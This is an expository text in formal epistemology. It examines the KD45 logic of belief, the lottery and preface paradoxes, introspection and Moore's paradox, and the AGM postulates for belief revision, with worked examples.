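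Let the threshold be 0.95, and suppose Ann treats 100 worlds as equally likely. In 94 of them it rains and her bus is late, in two it only rains, in two only the bus is late, and in two neither happens. Her credence in rain is 0.96, and so is her credence in a late bus, so she believes each. Her credence in both together is 0.94, so she does not believe the conjunction. In KD45 she believes what is true in every open world. The threshold rule lets each belief be false in a few worlds, and the conjunction is false in every world where either belief is false.

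The rule does preserve closure for single premises, because if p entails q, her credence in q is at least as high as her credence in p. Like the rule, fragmentation preserves closure for single premises but not closure under conjunction.

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. In one version, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99.

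1. Ann is certain that some ticket will win, so she believes it.
2. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. The same goes for each of the other tickets.
3. By closure, she believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. So she believes both that some ticket will win and that none will, which violates consistency.

If she gives up closure, the argument stops at line 2. Her credence that the first ten tickets will all lose is exactly 0.99, so she believes it. Her credence that the first eleven will all lose is 0.989, so she does not believe that, even though she believes of each of the eleven that it will lose.

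Her beliefs are still jointly inconsistent, since the 1,001 of them in lines 1 and 2 cannot all be true. But she never believes both p and ¬p, because her credences in them add up to 1. The threshold rule therefore satisfies axiom D without guaranteeing joint consistency. In KD45, axiom D does guarantee joint consistency, because closure combines any inconsistent beliefs into a single contradiction. With a threshold of 0.99, each belief has at most a 0.01 chance of being false. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, so such a set must have at least 100 members. Raising the threshold only increases the number of tickets needed to produce an inconsistency. At 0.9999, a lottery with 10,000 tickets is enough.

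Levi distinguishes this problem, about what to believe at one time, from the problem of how to change beliefs over time. Suppose Ann expands her belief set by adding "ticket 1 will lose", then "ticket 2 will lose", and so on. After 999 steps her beliefs entail that ticket 1,000 will win, although she has the same evidence against it as against all the others.

### The preface

Makinson, one of the founders of AGM, published the preface paradox in 1965. A historian has written a book of 1,000 claims.

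1. She has checked each claim carefully, and she believes each.
2. She knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book surely contains an error, and believes that at least one claim is false.
3. By closure, she believes that all 1,000 claims are true.
4. So her beliefs contradict each other.

This argument needs no threshold for belief, only the assumption that the historian is reasonable both in trusting her research and in admitting that she is fallible. Adding a threshold of 0.99 gives the same result. If her credence in each claim is 0.995 and the claims are independent, her credence that all are true is about 0.007 and her credence that at least one is false is about 0.993, so she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false. Harman extends the point from books to people, holding that a rational but fallible person ought to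 believe that at least one of her beliefs is false.

### Closure, consistency or the threshold

Kyburg gave up closure under conjunction, and Levi (2012), in *Deductive closure*, reviews their long disagreement over it. Makinson, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, also concludes that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain reasoning and that an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational, and looks for criteria for when it is reasonable to keep one. The historian can then believe each claim and the preface too. But someone may also accept every premise of an argument with several premises, agree that it is valid, and not accept the conclusion, without being at fault. Nor can a critic refute her just by showing that her beliefs cannot all be true. Neither KD45 nor AGM can model such a person, since both assume closure under conjunction.

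Keeping closure and the threshold while giving up consistency is worse, because Ann would then believe every sentence. Some logicians, including Graham Priest, avoid this result by denying that a contradiction entails everything. In their logics, some sentences are both true and false. Lewis rejects this because he thinks no truth could have a true negation, though he concedes that he cannot defend that claim on terms his opponents would accept.

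Levi keeps closure and consistency and gives up the threshold. On his view, a person who fully believes p sees no serious possibility that p is false, and high probability, even probability 1, does not guarantee this. If someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, the game will end with probability 1, but it could go on forever. So Ann does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, though she thinks it extremely likely.

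This is plausible for a lottery ticket but harder to accept elsewhere. Ann believed that it would rain, although her credence in rain was 0.96, well below her 0.999 credence that ticket 1 would lose. Levi must say either that she did not fully believe it would rain or that something other than probability made the difference. The preface is harder still for Levi, because he holds that an inquirer is committed to judging all her current full beliefs true. The historian must therefore either withdraw her admission of error or treat the claims in her book as merely very probable. Those who want closure, consistency and some link between belief and high credence have to replace the fixed threshold with a rule that also takes account of the agent's other credences.

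## Introspection: must a rational agent be right about what she believes?

A KD45 agent is never wrong about what she believes. Axioms 4 (Bp → BBp) and 5 (¬Bp → B¬Bp), together with D, make BBp equivalent to Bp and B¬Bp equivalent to ¬Bp. The best-known argument for any of these principles starts from Moore's sentence "p, but I don't believe that p", which nobody seems able to believe.

### Moore's paradox

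The sentence "There is a hen in the yard, but I do not believe that there is" could be true of Zoe if a hen sat silently outside, yet she would be irrational to believe it. Hintikka's explanation is the one already given for Moore's sentence about rain. From B(p ∧ ¬Bp), closure yields Bp and B¬Bp. Axiom 4 then yields BBp, and D rules out having both BBp and B¬Bp.

A second version is "there is a hen, but I believe that there is none". If Zoe believed this, she would believe that she believes there is no hen. A KD45 agent also believes that her own beliefs are consistent, so Zoe would conclude that she does not believe there is a hen, and she would then believe the first version too.

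Hintikka's argument needs axiom 4. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) gives a model with two worlds, each open only from the other, and p true only in the second. In the first world, Zoe believes p, because p is true in the only world she leaves open. In the second world, she does not believe p. So in the first world she believes "p, and I do not believe p", and her beliefs are consistent. Axiom 5 cannot replace axiom 4, because the agent also believes a Moore sentence in the three-world model used earlier to show that D and 5 do not imply 4.

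Rieger doubts that Moore's paradox shows that rational people satisfy axiom 4. Poor introspection seems to him more like poor eyesight than like believing a contradiction, and a weaker principle, B¬Bp → ¬Bp, is enough to rule out the Moore belief. It means that if an agent believes she lacks a belief, she does lack it. A Moore belief implies both Bp and B¬Bp, and under the principle B¬Bp implies ¬Bp, which contradicts Bp. The principle doesn't require her to have any beliefs about her beliefs, only that she never mistakenly believe she lacks one.

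Rieger defends this principle without appealing to introspection. Whoever believes a Moore sentence thereby makes its second half false, so she must have a false belief whether or not the first half is true. He proves that, given distribution, necessitation and D, the principle is necessary and sufficient to exclude every belief that is consistent but cannot be true once someone holds it. Hintikka had also refused to base axiom 4 on introspection, relying instead on the intuition that Moore beliefs are inconsistent. Rieger thinks that intuition supports only the weaker principle.

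Axiom 4 still has something in its favour. Roy Sorensen pointed to the sentence "it is raining, but I do not believe that I believe that it is raining". Someone could believe this and be right, so Rieger's principle permits it. Axiom 4 rules it out, because a person who believes p must then have BBp and BBBp, and BBBp conflicts with her belief that ¬BBp. But the sentence is so hard to take in that few people will have a firm intuition about it. Rieger acknowledges that his own defence also has a weak point. It assumes that nobody should hold beliefs of which at least one must be false, and the preface paradox casts doubt on that.

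### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Shoemaker would reject the comparison with eyesight. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out his argument, which imagines a man called George who is rational and intelligent and has the concept of belief, but cannot become aware of his own beliefs in the ordinary way. Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness.

George, Shoemaker's self-blind man, can see that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p", so he avoids doing so. He can also see that he should give the same answer to "is there a hen?" and "do you believe that there is a hen?". He will then speak and act just like everyone else. But if a self-blind man would do that, nobody could be sure that self-blindness is not the normal human condition. Shoemaker thinks it better to conclude that a rational person cannot be self-blind. On this view, awareness of one's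 beliefs is part of believing rationally, and axiom 4 does not depend on an inner sense that might fail.

Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, replies that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George could know what he believes without being introspectively aware of it, which would make self-blindness possible. Parrott, in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, is willing to grant that self-blindness is impossible, but argues that the best explanation still treats a person's beliefs and her beliefs about them as wholly distinct states. That makes it easier to understand how people can be ignorant of their own minds, or wrong about them.

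George's method matters more for the two axioms than this dispute does. Anyone who can answer "is there a hen?" can use the answer to say whether she believes that there is one. If she has no view on whether there is a dog, she can likewise say that she does not believe there is one. The method supports both axioms, but only for questions she considers. It does not show that she had the belief about her belief before she considered the question.

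People sometimes seem to be wrong about their own beliefs. Suppose Ann sincerely says that she believes an old bridge is safe, yet she always drives the long way round. One might say that she falsely believes that she believes it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), Shoemaker held that this is impossible and that every apparent case is really one of contradictory beliefs. Ann would then believe both that the bridge is safe and that it is not. On either description she violates KD45, since the first breaks BBp → Bp and the second breaks D.

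### Beliefs that fade

Williamson's objection to this kind of self-knowledge, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), starts from conditions that change gradually. Suppose Zoe hears clucking at eight in the morning and then nothing more. Her confidence that there is a hen falls so slowly that she cannot tell her state in one minute from her state in the next. By six in the evening she no longer believes it.

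1. Suppose that whenever she believes p, she knows that she does.
2. If she knows in one minute that she believes p, she still believes p in the next. Otherwise she would be judging that she believes p when an almost identical state, which she cannot tell apart from this one, would make the judgement false. That is too unreliable for knowledge.
3. She believes p at eight. By line 1 she knows that she does, so by line 2 she believes p at one minute past. Repeating this 600 times, she believes p at six.
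4. She does not believe p at six, so line 1 or line 2 is false.

Williamson rejects line 1. Axiom 4 requires less, because she need only believe that she believes p, and a belief may be true by luck. Line 2 has no counterpart for belief, so the argument does not refute the axiom.

Zoe's case still makes the axiom look demanding. In the last minute that she believes p, KD45 requires her to believe that she believes it, and a minute later it requires her to believe that she does not. Her belief about herself must therefore change exactly when her belief in p does, even though that shift is too small for her to notice. If she learns what she believes by monitoring herself, the two changes could coincide only by luck, but no luck is needed if Shoemaker is right that believing p already involves believing that one believes it. One can also stipulate that an ideal agent can detect any difference,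 however small, but then the axiom no longer applies to Zoe.

The same difficulty has a possible-worlds form. Aucher mentions the case of someone who looks at a distant tree to learn its height. Suppose the tree is 10 metres tall and she can judge its height to within one metre, so she leaves open every height from 9 to 11. She then knows that it is at least 9 metres tall. If it were 9 metres tall, she would leave open 8 and would not know this. So for all she knows, she does not know it, and accessibility is not transitive. Aucher cites a reply by Denis Bonnay and Paul Egré, who keep axiom 4 by changing the truth clause. They evaluate "she knows that she knows p" by looking again at the worlds open from the actual world, not at the worlds open from those. But on that clause the second "knows" adds nothing to the first, so the axiom holds but no longer expresses any insight into one's own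 mind.

### Sentences she has never considered

Axiom 4 only adds beliefs about beliefs that the agent already has. Axiom 5 adds a belief for every sentence she does not believe, including those that have never occurred to her. Zoe has never heard of quolls, which are small Australian marsupials, so she does not believe that there is one in the yard. Axiom 5 implies that she believes that she does not believe this, but she cannot have that belief without some idea of a quoll.

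Economists who study unawareness often say that an agent is unaware of p when she does not know p and does not know that she does not know it. For belief, that is ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬Bp, the negation of axiom 5. So, as *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) notes, an agent who satisfies negative introspection is aware of everything. The paper shows that unawareness also violates necessitation. It is provable that there either is or is not a quoll in the yard, but Zoe, who is unaware of quolls, has no belief about it. Her unawareness therefore counts against logical omniscience too, and anyone who defended omniscience by reading K as a set of commitments can try the same defence here.

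The defence works less well for axiom 5. Suppose Zoe had unlimited time to work out what her beliefs commit her to. If they commit her to p, she will eventually discover this by finding a proof. To discover that they don't, she must establish that no proof exists, and no algorithm can always do that in first-order logic.

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argued that ordinary possible worlds cannot represent unawareness. One of their assumptions is that an agent never knows that she is unaware of a particular thing. Fritz and Lederman, in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016), reply that the argument requires the assumptions to hold in every world, including worlds that the agent merely leaves open. If the assumptions need only hold in worlds that represent real situations, ordinary models can represent unawareness. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*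 (2024) instead gives an unaware agent no open worlds. This requires a new truth clause for belief, because under the usual one an agent with no open worlds believes everything.

A simpler repair uses the awareness operator A from the logic of explicit belief to restrict the axiom to sentences the agent is aware of: (Ap ∧ ¬Bp) → B¬Bp. George's method supports this version, since someone who is aware of p can ask herself whether p. The restriction avoids the objection from quolls but not the one from fading beliefs.

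### Trusting each of one's beliefs

Closure and axiom 5 together imply something that looks less innocent than either. For every p, the agent believes that if she believes p, then p is true: B(Bp → p). If she believes p, she also believes Bp → p by closure, since p entails it. If she does not believe p, then by axiom 5 she believes that she does not, and ¬Bp also entails Bp → p.

- If Bp, then she believes p. Since Bp → p follows from p, she believes it by closure.
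- If ¬Bp, then B¬Bp by axiom 5. Since Bp → p follows from ¬Bp, she believes it by closure.

B(Bp → p) is a theorem of KD45, but Bp → p is not, because the agent can be wrong. The logic therefore requires her to believe something that it does not guarantee to be true. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such a reasoner conceited. Rieger counts this result against axiom 5, because he thinks an ideal agent who is fallible should be aware that she is. He cites Peter Milne, who had judged KD45 "much too strong" partly for this reason.

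The conceit is mild when we consider one belief at a time. If Zoe believes that there is a hen, she leaves open no world without one, so she can hardly think that she may be wrong about it. If she has no view on whether there is a dog (q), B(Bq → q) means only that she believes that either she does not believe there is a dog or there is one, so she isn't claiming to be a reliable judge of dogs. Dropping axiom 5 would not make her more modest in any attractive sense. By closure, she can leave open that she falsely believes p only if she does not believe p, so she would gain only uncertainty about which beliefs she has.

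Zoe's immodesty becomes serious when she puts these beliefs together. With two atomic sentences there are only sixteen things to believe, up to logical equivalence, and Zoe believes of each that she does not falsely believe it. By closure under conjunction, she then believes that she has no false belief about the yard, even if the clucking comes from a radio. Halpern, in *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013), reaches a similar result from probability. If belief is probability 1 and the agent has one fixed probability function, KD45 is the complete logic of belief. The agent can then have false beliefs, but the worlds in which she does together have probability 0.

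Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, thinks that rational people should believe that some of their beliefs are false, since the history of science and their own past are full of reasonable beliefs that turned out false. He shows that a KD45 agent cannot believe this if "some belief" ranges over all sets of worlds. By D, some world v is compatible with her beliefs. She believes every instance of Bp → p, so v must also be compatible with what she believes in v. If she had a false belief in v, its content would be true in every world compatible with her beliefs there, including v itself, so it would be both true and false in v.

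Steinsvold reinterprets the quantifier so that "some belief" can also refer to beliefs in other models that match the current one in everything but the sentence in question. A KD45 agent can then trust each of her beliefs singly and still believe that some are false. The drawback is that "she has a false belief" becomes true of every agent in every world, even one who is right about everything that the model represents. Steinsvold accepts this because the belief that one has a false belief cannot be mistaken. If that belief were false, it would itself be a false belief, which would make it true. Ding, in *On the Logic of Belief and Propositional Quantification*, instead axiomatises extensions of KD45, including the usual one, in which an agent can express "everything I believe is true".

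### Belief as possible knowledge

In 2006, Stalnaker proposed deriving KD45 from principles that connect belief with knowledge. Here □p means "she knows that p". Knowledge satisfies distribution, necessitation, T (□p → p) and positive introspection (□p → □□p), but not negative introspection. Five further axioms concern belief.

| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Bp → ¬B¬p | Her beliefs are consistent. |
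| □p → Bp | She believes whatever she knows. |
| Bp → □Bp | If she believes p, she knows that she does. |
| ¬Bp → □¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she knows that she does not. |
| Bp → B□p | If she believes p, she believes that she knows it. |

The last axiom fits only a strong kind of belief. According to *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016), Stalnaker used "belief" to mean subjective certainty.

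These axioms make belief definable: Bp is equivalent to ¬□¬□p. An agent believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows p.

- Suppose Bp. Then B□p by the last axiom, so ¬B¬□p by consistency. She believes whatever she knows, so she does not know ¬□p, which gives ¬□¬□p.
- Suppose ¬Bp. Then □¬Bp by the fourth axiom. She also knows that knowing p implies believing it, so she knows that she does not know p: □¬□p.

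Axioms 4 and 5 for belief follow. If she believes p, she knows that she does, and therefore believes that she does. Likewise, if she does not believe p, she knows and therefore believes that she does not. Klein, Roy and Gratzl show in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* that the logic of belief in this system is exactly KD45.

The derivation does not independently support introspection, because it starts from a stronger assumption. The third and fourth axioms rest on the idea that people have direct access to their beliefs, though not to whether those beliefs are true. But Bp → □Bp is line 1 of the fading-belief argument, the line that Williamson rejects. Removing this axiom would not help, since Klein, Roy and Gratzl prove that it follows from the others. Someone persuaded by Williamson would have to give up at least one other axiom too. The fourth is an obvious candidate,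 because it fails in the same way if Zoe's confidence slowly rises during the day.

Klein, Roy and Gratzl ask what happens to belief if knowledge is not positively introspective. The answer depends on how one sets up the system. If one keeps Stalnaker's five axioms and drops positive introspection for knowledge (□p → □□p), the logic of belief is still KD45. One can instead start from the definition Bp ↔ ¬□¬□p and a suitable logic of knowledge. With □p → □□p, the two approaches give the same system. Without it, belief on the second approach loses positive and negative introspection and closure under conjunction.

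The notion of belief that remains is peculiar. In an example from Klein, Roy and Gratzl, a company will hire two of n applicants, and the logic allows an agent to believe of each applicant that he or she will be hired. With 100 applicants, the agent's credence that a given applicant will be hired must be 2% or less for at least one of them, yet she believes that this applicant will be hired. She also does not believe that the applicant will be rejected, though her credence in that is at least 98%. Klein, Roy and Gratzl conclude that "possibly known" in this logic is neither high confidence nor certainty.

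Even so, the agent can never believe a Moore sentence, p ∧ ¬Bp. If she knew it, she would know p and therefore believe p, since by definition she believes whatever, for all she knows, she knows. But ¬Bp would also be true, because knowledge implies truth. So she cannot know a Moore sentence. Because this is provable, she knows that she does not know the sentence, and so by the definition she does not believe it. Klein, Roy and Gratzl found that an infinite series of related but stronger conditions, added to a few simple principles, completely describes this kind of belief. This agrees with Rieger's result that immunity to Moore's paradox requires much less than axiom 4.

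### A sentence about one's own belief

So far the agent could have beliefs about her beliefs, but no sentence has referred to itself. In 1978 Tyler Burge drew attention to the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true", and attributed the paradox it raises to the medieval logician John Buridan. Let s be the claim that this sentence is true when "I" refers to the agent. The sentence is true exactly when she does not believe s, so s ↔ ¬Bs. Caie argues that this equivalence is plausibly a logical truth about truth, so an omniscient agent believes it. Consistency, closure, omniscience and axiom 4 then lead to a contradiction.

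1. B(s ↔ ¬Bs), by omniscience.
2. Suppose Bs. Then B¬Bs, from line 1 by closure.
3. BBs, from Bs by axiom 4. With line 2 this violates D, so ¬Bs.
4. Lines 1 to 3 prove ¬Bs from the principles alone, so by necessitation she believes it: B¬Bs.
5. Bs, from lines 1 and 4 by closure. This contradicts line 3.

With axiom 5, line 4 follows directly from line 3. The sentence s is equivalent to the Moore sentence s ∧ ¬Bs, because s is equivalent to ¬Bs.

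Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, derives a more general result. If the language can express self-referential sentences, then distribution, necessitation and axiom 4 yield B(Bp → p) → Bp, the belief version of a theorem that Martin Löb proved about provability in arithmetic. The proof uses a sentence equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then p". By this theorem, an agent can trust her belief in p, that is, believe Bp → p, only if she already believes p. But a KD45 agent believes Bp → p for every p, so she would believe every sentence, which axiom D rules out.

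One way out is to give up axiom 4. Caie offers a model with the same pattern as Yamada's, in which there are two worlds, each open only from the other, and s is true in one and false in the other. The agent there is consistent, omniscient and closed. A less drastic response is to question line 4, which assumes that she both satisfies D and axiom 4 and believes that she does. Suppose that w and v are both open from w, that only w is open from v, and that s is true in w and false in v. The equivalence holds in both worlds. In w she satisfies D and every instance of axiom 4, but she leaves open v, where she violates axiom 4. So an agent can be positively introspective as long as she does not believe that she is.

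Caie has shown elsewhere that weakening the logic of "not", "and" and "or" lets an agent keep all the principles, including axiom 5. But he thinks such a change needs independent motivation, and whether it has any is controversial. Another option is to deny that s ↔ ¬Bs is true. Philosophers often deny the corresponding equivalence for the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", but that equivalence is contradictory in classical logic. The two-world models show that s ↔ ¬Bs is not, so there is less reason to deny it.

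The last option is to keep such sentences out of the language, as the standard languages of KD45 and AGM do. Ahrenbach objects that this makes the logic unfit for human-like agents, who understand such sentences. He adds that logicians already admit self-reference when they define common knowledge and common belief. This comparison is weaker, because although a group's common belief in p implies that everyone believes both p and that p is common belief, the definition doesn't produce a sentence equivalent to the denial that someone believes that very sentence, and KD45 with common belief has ordinary models. Restricting the language is therefore reasonable for agents who reason about hens, dogs and one another's beliefs, but it fails for agents who can also talk about the truth of their own sentences.

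## The AGM postulates for revising beliefs

KD45 describes an agent's beliefs at one moment. AGM theorists ask which belief set should replace her current one, K, once she learns that p.

The simplest answer is expansion, written K+p. The agent adds p to her beliefs, draws all the consequences and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).

Zoe did this when her neighbour told her about the dog, and it worked because the news was compatible with what she already believed. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives an example where it does not work. In a simplified version, Ann has three beliefs about a bird in a trap:

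- It is a swan (s).
- It is European (e).
- If it is a European swan, it is white (r, short for (s ∧ e) → w). She believes this because she believes that all European swans are white.

Together these entail that the bird is white, so w is in K. Then Ann looks into the trap and sees that the bird is black. If she expands K by ¬w, she believes both w and ¬w, and therefore every sentence.

Ann cannot expand by ¬w first and restore consistency afterwards, because there is only one inconsistent belief set, the set of all sentences. Zoe would reach the same set if she expanded by "there is no hen", so the set doesn't show which beliefs either of them started with. Ann has to give up enough beliefs to make ¬w consistent with the rest before she adds it.

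An operation that does this is a revision, written K∗p. AGM theorists assume that for each K and p there is exactly one K∗p. Gärdenfors admits that this is a strong assumption, because the available information often does not single out one result. He and his colleagues define K+p explicitly, but for K∗p they only lay down postulates that every rational revision should satisfy. Many different operations satisfy these postulates.

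### The six basic postulates

1. Closure: K∗p = Cn(K∗p). Ann's new beliefs include all their consequences, as her old ones did. The result is then a belief set again. Whatever counts for or against logical closure at a single time counts equally here.

2. Success: p ∈ K∗p. After learning p, she believes p. The theory applies once she has decided to trust the information, so a rumour that she dismisses is not an input at all. Several theorists reject this postulate, because people may reasonably refuse some inputs.

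3. Inclusion: K∗p ⊆ K+p. She comes to believe nothing that does not follow from p together with her old beliefs. Learning that the gate is green gives her no licence to believe that it is Tuesday. If p contradicts K, then K+p contains every sentence, and Inclusion rules out nothing.

4. Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K+p ⊆ K∗p. If p is compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all, adds p and draws the consequences. The motive is what Gärdenfors calls informational economy. Information usually costs something to get, so she should not throw it away needlessly.

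5. Consistency: if p is consistent, so is K∗p. This holds even if K was inconsistent, so one consistent piece of news is enough to rescue an agent who believed everything. When p is itself a contradiction, Success makes K∗p inconsistent.

6. Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗q. What she learns should matter, and the wording should not. "It is not both a swan and European" must have the same effect on her as "either it is not a swan or it is not European".

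Inclusion and Vacuity together make revision the same as expansion whenever p is compatible with K:

1. Suppose ¬p ∉ K.
2. K∗p ⊆ K+p, by Inclusion.
3. K+p ⊆ K∗p, by Vacuity.
4. So K∗p = K+p.

Preservation follows. Expansion removes nothing, so K ⊆ K+p, and by line 4 K ⊆ K∗p. The converse also holds. If K∗p contains all of K, then by Success it also contains p, and by Closure it contains everything that follows from K and p together, which is K+p. Given Closure and Success, Vacuity and Preservation are therefore equivalent. If K is consistent and she already believes p, learning p changes nothing, because K+p is just K.

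### Learning two things at once

The basic postulates constrain each revision separately, except that logically equivalent inputs must give the same result. The last two postulates connect what Ann would believe on learning one thing with what she would believe on learning another.

7. Superexpansion: K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q. If she learns p and q together, she believes nothing that she would not have believed by revising by p and then simply adding q.

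8. Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p ∧ q). If q is compatible with what she would believe after learning p, then learning both together gives her everything that she would have had by revising by p and adding q.

So when q is compatible with K∗p, revising by p ∧ q gives the same beliefs as revising by p and then adding q. Gärdenfors's reason is that the smallest change that accommodates both p and q ought to be the smallest change that accommodates p, followed by adding q if that causes no conflict. Superexpansion and Subexpansion generalise Inclusion and Vacuity. If p is a tautology and K is consistent, K∗p is K and p ∧ q is equivalent to q, so Superexpansion becomes K∗q ⊆ K+q, which is Inclusion, and Subexpansion becomes Vacuity.

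Together, the eight postulates imply that two pieces of information have the same effect on an agent's beliefs if each would lead the agent to believe the other. For example, if Ann would conclude that it is Sunday (q) on learning that the church bells are ringing (p), and would conclude that the bells are ringing on learning that it is Sunday, then she would end up with the same beliefs whichever she learned.

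1. q ∈ K∗p and p ∈ K∗q, by assumption.
2. K∗p is consistent, by Consistency, so it does not contain ¬q.
3. K∗(p ∧ q) = (K∗p)+q, by Superexpansion and Subexpansion. Since q is already in K∗p, this is just K∗p.
4. By the same argument with p and q exchanged, K∗(q ∧ p) = K∗q.
5. K∗p = K∗q, by Extensionality.

The philosopher Hans Rott proved that, given the six basic postulates, the last two are together equivalent to the condition that K∗(p ∨ q) is K∗p, K∗q, or their intersection. If Zoe learns that the hen or the dog has escaped, her new beliefs are those she would have had on learning that the hen has, those she would have had on learning that the dog has, or those common to both cases.

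### What Ann may believe about the swan

Applied to the bird in the trap, the postulates show that Ann must give something up.

1. ¬w ∈ K∗¬w, by Success.
2. Suppose that s, e and r are all still in K∗¬w. Then w is too, by Closure.
3. K∗¬w is then inconsistent, although ¬w is consistent. This violates Consistency.

So she has to give up at least one of the three beliefs. Inclusion and Vacuity do not determine which. K+¬w contains every sentence, so Inclusion rules out nothing, and Vacuity does not apply because w is in K.

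There are four possible worlds in which the bird is not white.

| World | Swan (s) | European (e) | European swans rule (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | true | true | false |
| v2 | true | false | true |
| v3 | false | true | true |
| v4 | false | false | true |

Ann's new beliefs must leave open at least one of these worlds and no others. This allows fifteen outcomes, and the eight postulates permit all of them. If she leaves open only v1, she keeps her beliefs about the bird and concludes that some European swans are not white. If she leaves open only v2, she concludes that the bird comes from elsewhere. If she leaves open only v3, she concludes that it is not a swan. If she leaves open v1, v2 and v3, she believes that exactly one of her three old beliefs is false but has no view on which.

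She cannot keep two of the three and suspend judgement on the third, because any two of them together with ¬w entail that the third is false.

Subexpansion and Superexpansion do restrict how her revisions on learning different things relate to each other. Suppose she would leave open v1, v2 and v3 on learning only that the bird is not white. If she had instead learned at once that it is not white and that it is a swan, she would have to leave open v1 and v2. But if learning only that it is not white would have led her to conclude that it is not a swan, the two postulates do not restrict what she believes on learning both facts together.

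If Ann gives up the general belief, she still has to decide which of its consequences to keep. Gärdenfors points out that "all European swans are white" entails "all European swans except the one in the trap are white" and "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white". Both weaker claims are compatible with what Ann has seen, and she may keep either or neither.

Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic alone to settle which beliefs to give up. Yet people do not treat the options as equally good. In the original version of the example, the person who finds the black bird believes that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is part of Europe. Testa (2024) remarks in *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* that it would hardly be rational to give up the belief that Sweden is part of Europe and keep the belief about swans. The postulates do not supply this preference, so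 AGM theorists add a ranking of beliefs or of possible worlds.

### How minimal is the change?

A rational agent should not literally change her beliefs as little as possible, though theorists often sum up AGM that way. Suppose Zoe believes that there is a hen (p), has no view on whether there is a dog (q), and then learns that there is no hen. Her old beliefs included p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q, because both follow from p. She cannot keep both, since together they entail p. If she gives up both, she gives up more than she needs to, because she could keep one without contradiction. But if she keeps p ∨ q, she must conclude that there is a dog, and if she keeps p ∨ ¬q, that there is none. Either way, she forms an opinion about dogs just from learning that there is no hen. The same happens with every other question on which she had no view. Gärdenfors cites Alchourrón and Makinson's 1982 proof of the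 general result that someone who always gives up as little as she can ends up with an opinion on everything as soon as she learns something that contradicts her beliefs.

The postulates do not demand this, but they also permit the opposite extreme. Consider a forgetful agent who follows two rules:

- If p is compatible with K, she expands: K∗p = K+p.
- If p contradicts K, she forgets everything else: K∗p = Cn({p}).

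If this agent sees a black bird where she expected a white one, she forgets where she lives, yet she satisfies all eight postulates. The six basic ones are easy to check. Both rules give results that are closed and contain p. By the first rule, revision equals expansion when p is compatible with K, so Vacuity and Inclusion hold. Otherwise K+p contains every sentence, so Inclusion still holds. Both results are consistent if p is, and equivalent inputs fall under the same rule. Superexpansion and Subexpansion require comparing K∗(p ∧ q) with (K∗p)+q, and there are three cases.

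1. If p contradicts K, so does p ∧ q. She forgets everything else either way, and both sets are Cn({p, q}).
2. If p ∧ q is compatible with K, so is p. She expands either way, and both sets are Cn(K ∪ {p, q}).
3. If p is compatible with K but p ∧ q is not, then K∗(p ∧ q) is Cn({p, q}). K∗p is K+p, which contains ¬q, so (K∗p)+q contains every sentence. Superexpansion therefore holds, and Subexpansion does not apply.

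One way to avoid Zoe's arbitrary choice between p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q is to keep only what all the largest safe parts of K have in common. According to Gärdenfors, whenever the new information p conflicts with K, this leaves only Cn({p}), which is all the forgetful agent keeps. The postulates therefore protect old beliefs only when the new information is compatible with all of them. Minimal change motivates some of the postulates, but it does not follow from them.

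### Protecting irrelevant beliefs

In *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, Parikh (1999) proposes an extra condition that excludes the forgetful agent. His example is someone who believes only that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful. She then meets Susan and finds that Susan is not beautiful. She should still believe that Barbara is rich, because she sees no connection between the two beliefs. It would be different if she believed that Barbara had made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

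Parikh makes "no connection" precise by dividing up the atomic sentences. K splits into two parts if K = Cn({a, c}), where a and c have no atomic sentences in common. Suppose that K splits in this way, and that the new information p has no atomic sentences in common with c. Then the agent should revise only the first part and add c back unchanged:

K∗p = (Cn({a})∗p)+c.

Here Cn({a})∗p is a revision within the part of the language that does not contain the atomic sentences of c.

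The forgetful agent violates this condition, and Parikh shows that her final beliefs also depend on the order in which she hears unrelated news. Suppose she believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. If she hears first that Barbara is rich and then that Susan is not beautiful, she ends up with no view on whether Barbara is rich. If she hears them in the opposite order, she ends up believing that Barbara is rich.

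Parikh proved that the condition is compatible with the six basic postulates by constructing an operation that satisfies them all. The operation uses the fact that every belief set has a single finest division into unrelated parts. Parikh proved this for languages with finitely many atomic sentences, and *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson 2007) extended the proof to infinite ones. When p contradicts K, the agent discards the parts that share atomic sentences with p and keeps the others, though Parikh notes that one could use a better revision on the affected parts. His operation can violate Superexpansion, but he sees no strong intuitive reason for the last two postulates. The condition can be met without violating Superexpansion, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM postulates are compatible with relevance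 conditions of this kind.

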